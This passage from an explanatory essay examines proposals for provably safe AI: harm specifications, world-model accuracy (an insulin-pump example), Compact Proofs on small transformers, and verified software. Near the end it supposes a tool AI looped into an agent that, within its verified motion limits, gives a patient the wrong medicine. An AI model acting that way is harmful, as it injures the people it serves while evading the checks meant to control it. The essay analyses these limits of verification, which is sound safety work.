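No variable in the program represents harm, so somebody has to replace the word with something the program can calculate. A first attempt might require that the pump never deliver more than a certain dose per hour. A verifier can check this without any information about the patient. But the specification is too weak, like "ys is in order", because a pump that never delivers any insulin also satisfies it, and a patient who depends on insulin would die.

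A better specification is that the patient's blood sugar stays between 4 and 10, in the usual units. To prove this, the verifier needs a world model that predicts how the body responds. A very crude one is

new level = old level + m − s × dose

where m is the effect of a meal and s is how far one unit of insulin lowers the level. Suppose that s differs between patients and from day to day, but that the doctors are confident it lies between 1 and 3.

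A patient's level is 9, and a meal is about to raise it by 4. If the pump delivers 3 units, the new level is 10 when s is 1, and 4 when s is 3. Both are just within the limits, so the verifier can prove that this dose is safe for every value of s in the model. But if exercise has made the patient unusually sensitive to insulin, and s is really 6, the same dose would be dangerously large. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only values between 1 and 3.

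The doctors could widen the range to between 1 and 6. The dose would then have to be at least 3 units, in case s is 1, and at most 1.5 units, in case s is 6. No dose meets both conditions, so this more cautious world model makes the specification impossible to satisfy. A doctor who measured the patient's sensitivity could still easily choose a good dose.

Even a perfect model of blood sugar would not be enough to determine whether the pump harmed the patient. The pump could cause an infection, for example, which the specification does not cover. The word "harm" also implies a comparison. If the patient survives with lasting damage, the pump has done better than no treatment but worse than the best available treatment. Someone has to choose the comparison before a verifier can check for harm.

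Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal definitions of harm and causation, but accept that harm is a vague concept with disputed cases. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. One could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

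To make progress, they suggest that people write specifications for limited properties, such as that a robot never hits anything, or audit specifications that an AI has assembled from smaller parts. They also suggest that a specification could use a neural network to recognise something hard to define, such as a person in a camera image. The proof would then depend on the network recognising people correctly, which is the kind of behaviour the framework was meant to guarantee.

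Deciding who approves the specification also becomes harder. A single user can settle what "remove duplicates" means, but a specification of acceptable risk concerns everyone the AI system might affect, and they may disagree.

### Can the world model be good enough?

The most common objection is that the physical world is too complicated to model accurately enough for a proof. Engineers use models of cars, aircraft and buildings, but treat the results as estimates because materials vary, sensors fail and people do unexpected things. A proof that uses such a model inherits the model's errors. The necessary data may also be missing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

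They give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is safe according to the model will remain safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

A model has to be very accurate for a proof that relies on it to guarantee much over time. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each decision, the proof guarantees the patient's safety with a probability of about 97 per cent for one day but only 42 per cent for 30 days. Patients may well be safer than that, since a wrong model does not always cause harm, but the proof can't show that they are.

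The second reply is that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that reliably work. If the world is predictable enough for such plans, it should be predictable enough for a good world model. This reply is less convincing, because a plan can require less knowledge than a guarantee. A burglar needs to find only one open window, while the owner has to know about all of them. An attacker can also try something, see what happens and adjust.

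The third reply is that every approach to AI safety involves assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this leaves the problem unsolved, because anyone relying on the proof must now be convinced that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would be a problem.

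Moving the problem into the assumptions helps when experts can assess them. For Signal, the assumptions are about what an attacker can do and how a processor works, and experts can read and criticise them. This is much harder in other cases, such as a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

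A narrower, more realistic requirement would be for the machine to refuse to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. This involves only two pieces of text, the requested sequence and the list, so a verifier can check it almost as easily as sorting. It would not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and it would be useless if the owner could replace the machine's software. Still, it would block some attacks, and people could see exactly which ones.

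### Proofs about the network itself

A different approach would be to prove that the neural network itself behaves well, which would remove the need to turn its knowledge into code. The best-known recent attempt is Compact Proofs, published in 2024. Gross and colleagues trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of a few numbers, and then proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

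The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. For four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64^4 inputs, or about 17 million, which a computer can check. A real language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs, which use an understanding of how the network works to cover many inputs at once.

The result was close to negative for proving things about large networks. The computation needed to verify even the shorter proofs grew almost with the cube of the network's width, meaning the number of values it uses to represent each item of input. A network 100 times as wide would take almost a million times as much computation to verify. The network studied also had one simple task with an exact specification, and nobody has an exact specification for everything a chatbot should do.

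Hatfield-Dodds also considers networks with even a few billion parameters impossible to verify with current tools. He adds that a proof must account for how computers round numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 is 1, but in the 64-bit format that most programs use for decimal numbers it is 0, because the format cannot store 10^16 + 1 exactly. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic therefore describes a different network from the one that runs.

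These difficulties do not count against Tegmark's proposal. They are a reason to prefer it, because the proofs would be about ordinary programs.

### Replacing networks or securing software

A more modest plan is to use proofs to protect the software that people and AI systems already depend on, such as encryption, operating systems and the programs that control access to computers. This plan requires neither a formal definition of human values nor a proof about a neural network. The specifications describe what software may do with its data, and experts have already written many of them. Proofs would be one layer of protection among several, because an attacker can still exploit what the specification leaves out, such as how long a calculation takes. DeepMind's work on Signal fits this plan well.

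Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software, but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety. Tegmark's proposal also requires developers to stop deploying their most powerful networks. If networks remain better than explicit programs at some valuable tasks, a company that deploys networks will have an advantage over one that does not.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that a powerful AI system would remain just a tool. A user could ask it for the best action, expressed as commands for a robot. A short program could then carry out the commands, report what happened and ask again, which would turn the tool into an agent that acts on its own.

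Verified programs would make such a robot more predictable but would not solve the problem. Even if a proof guaranteed that the robot's arm never moves too fast or hits anything, the agent could still use slow, careful movements to put the wrong medicine into a patient's cup.
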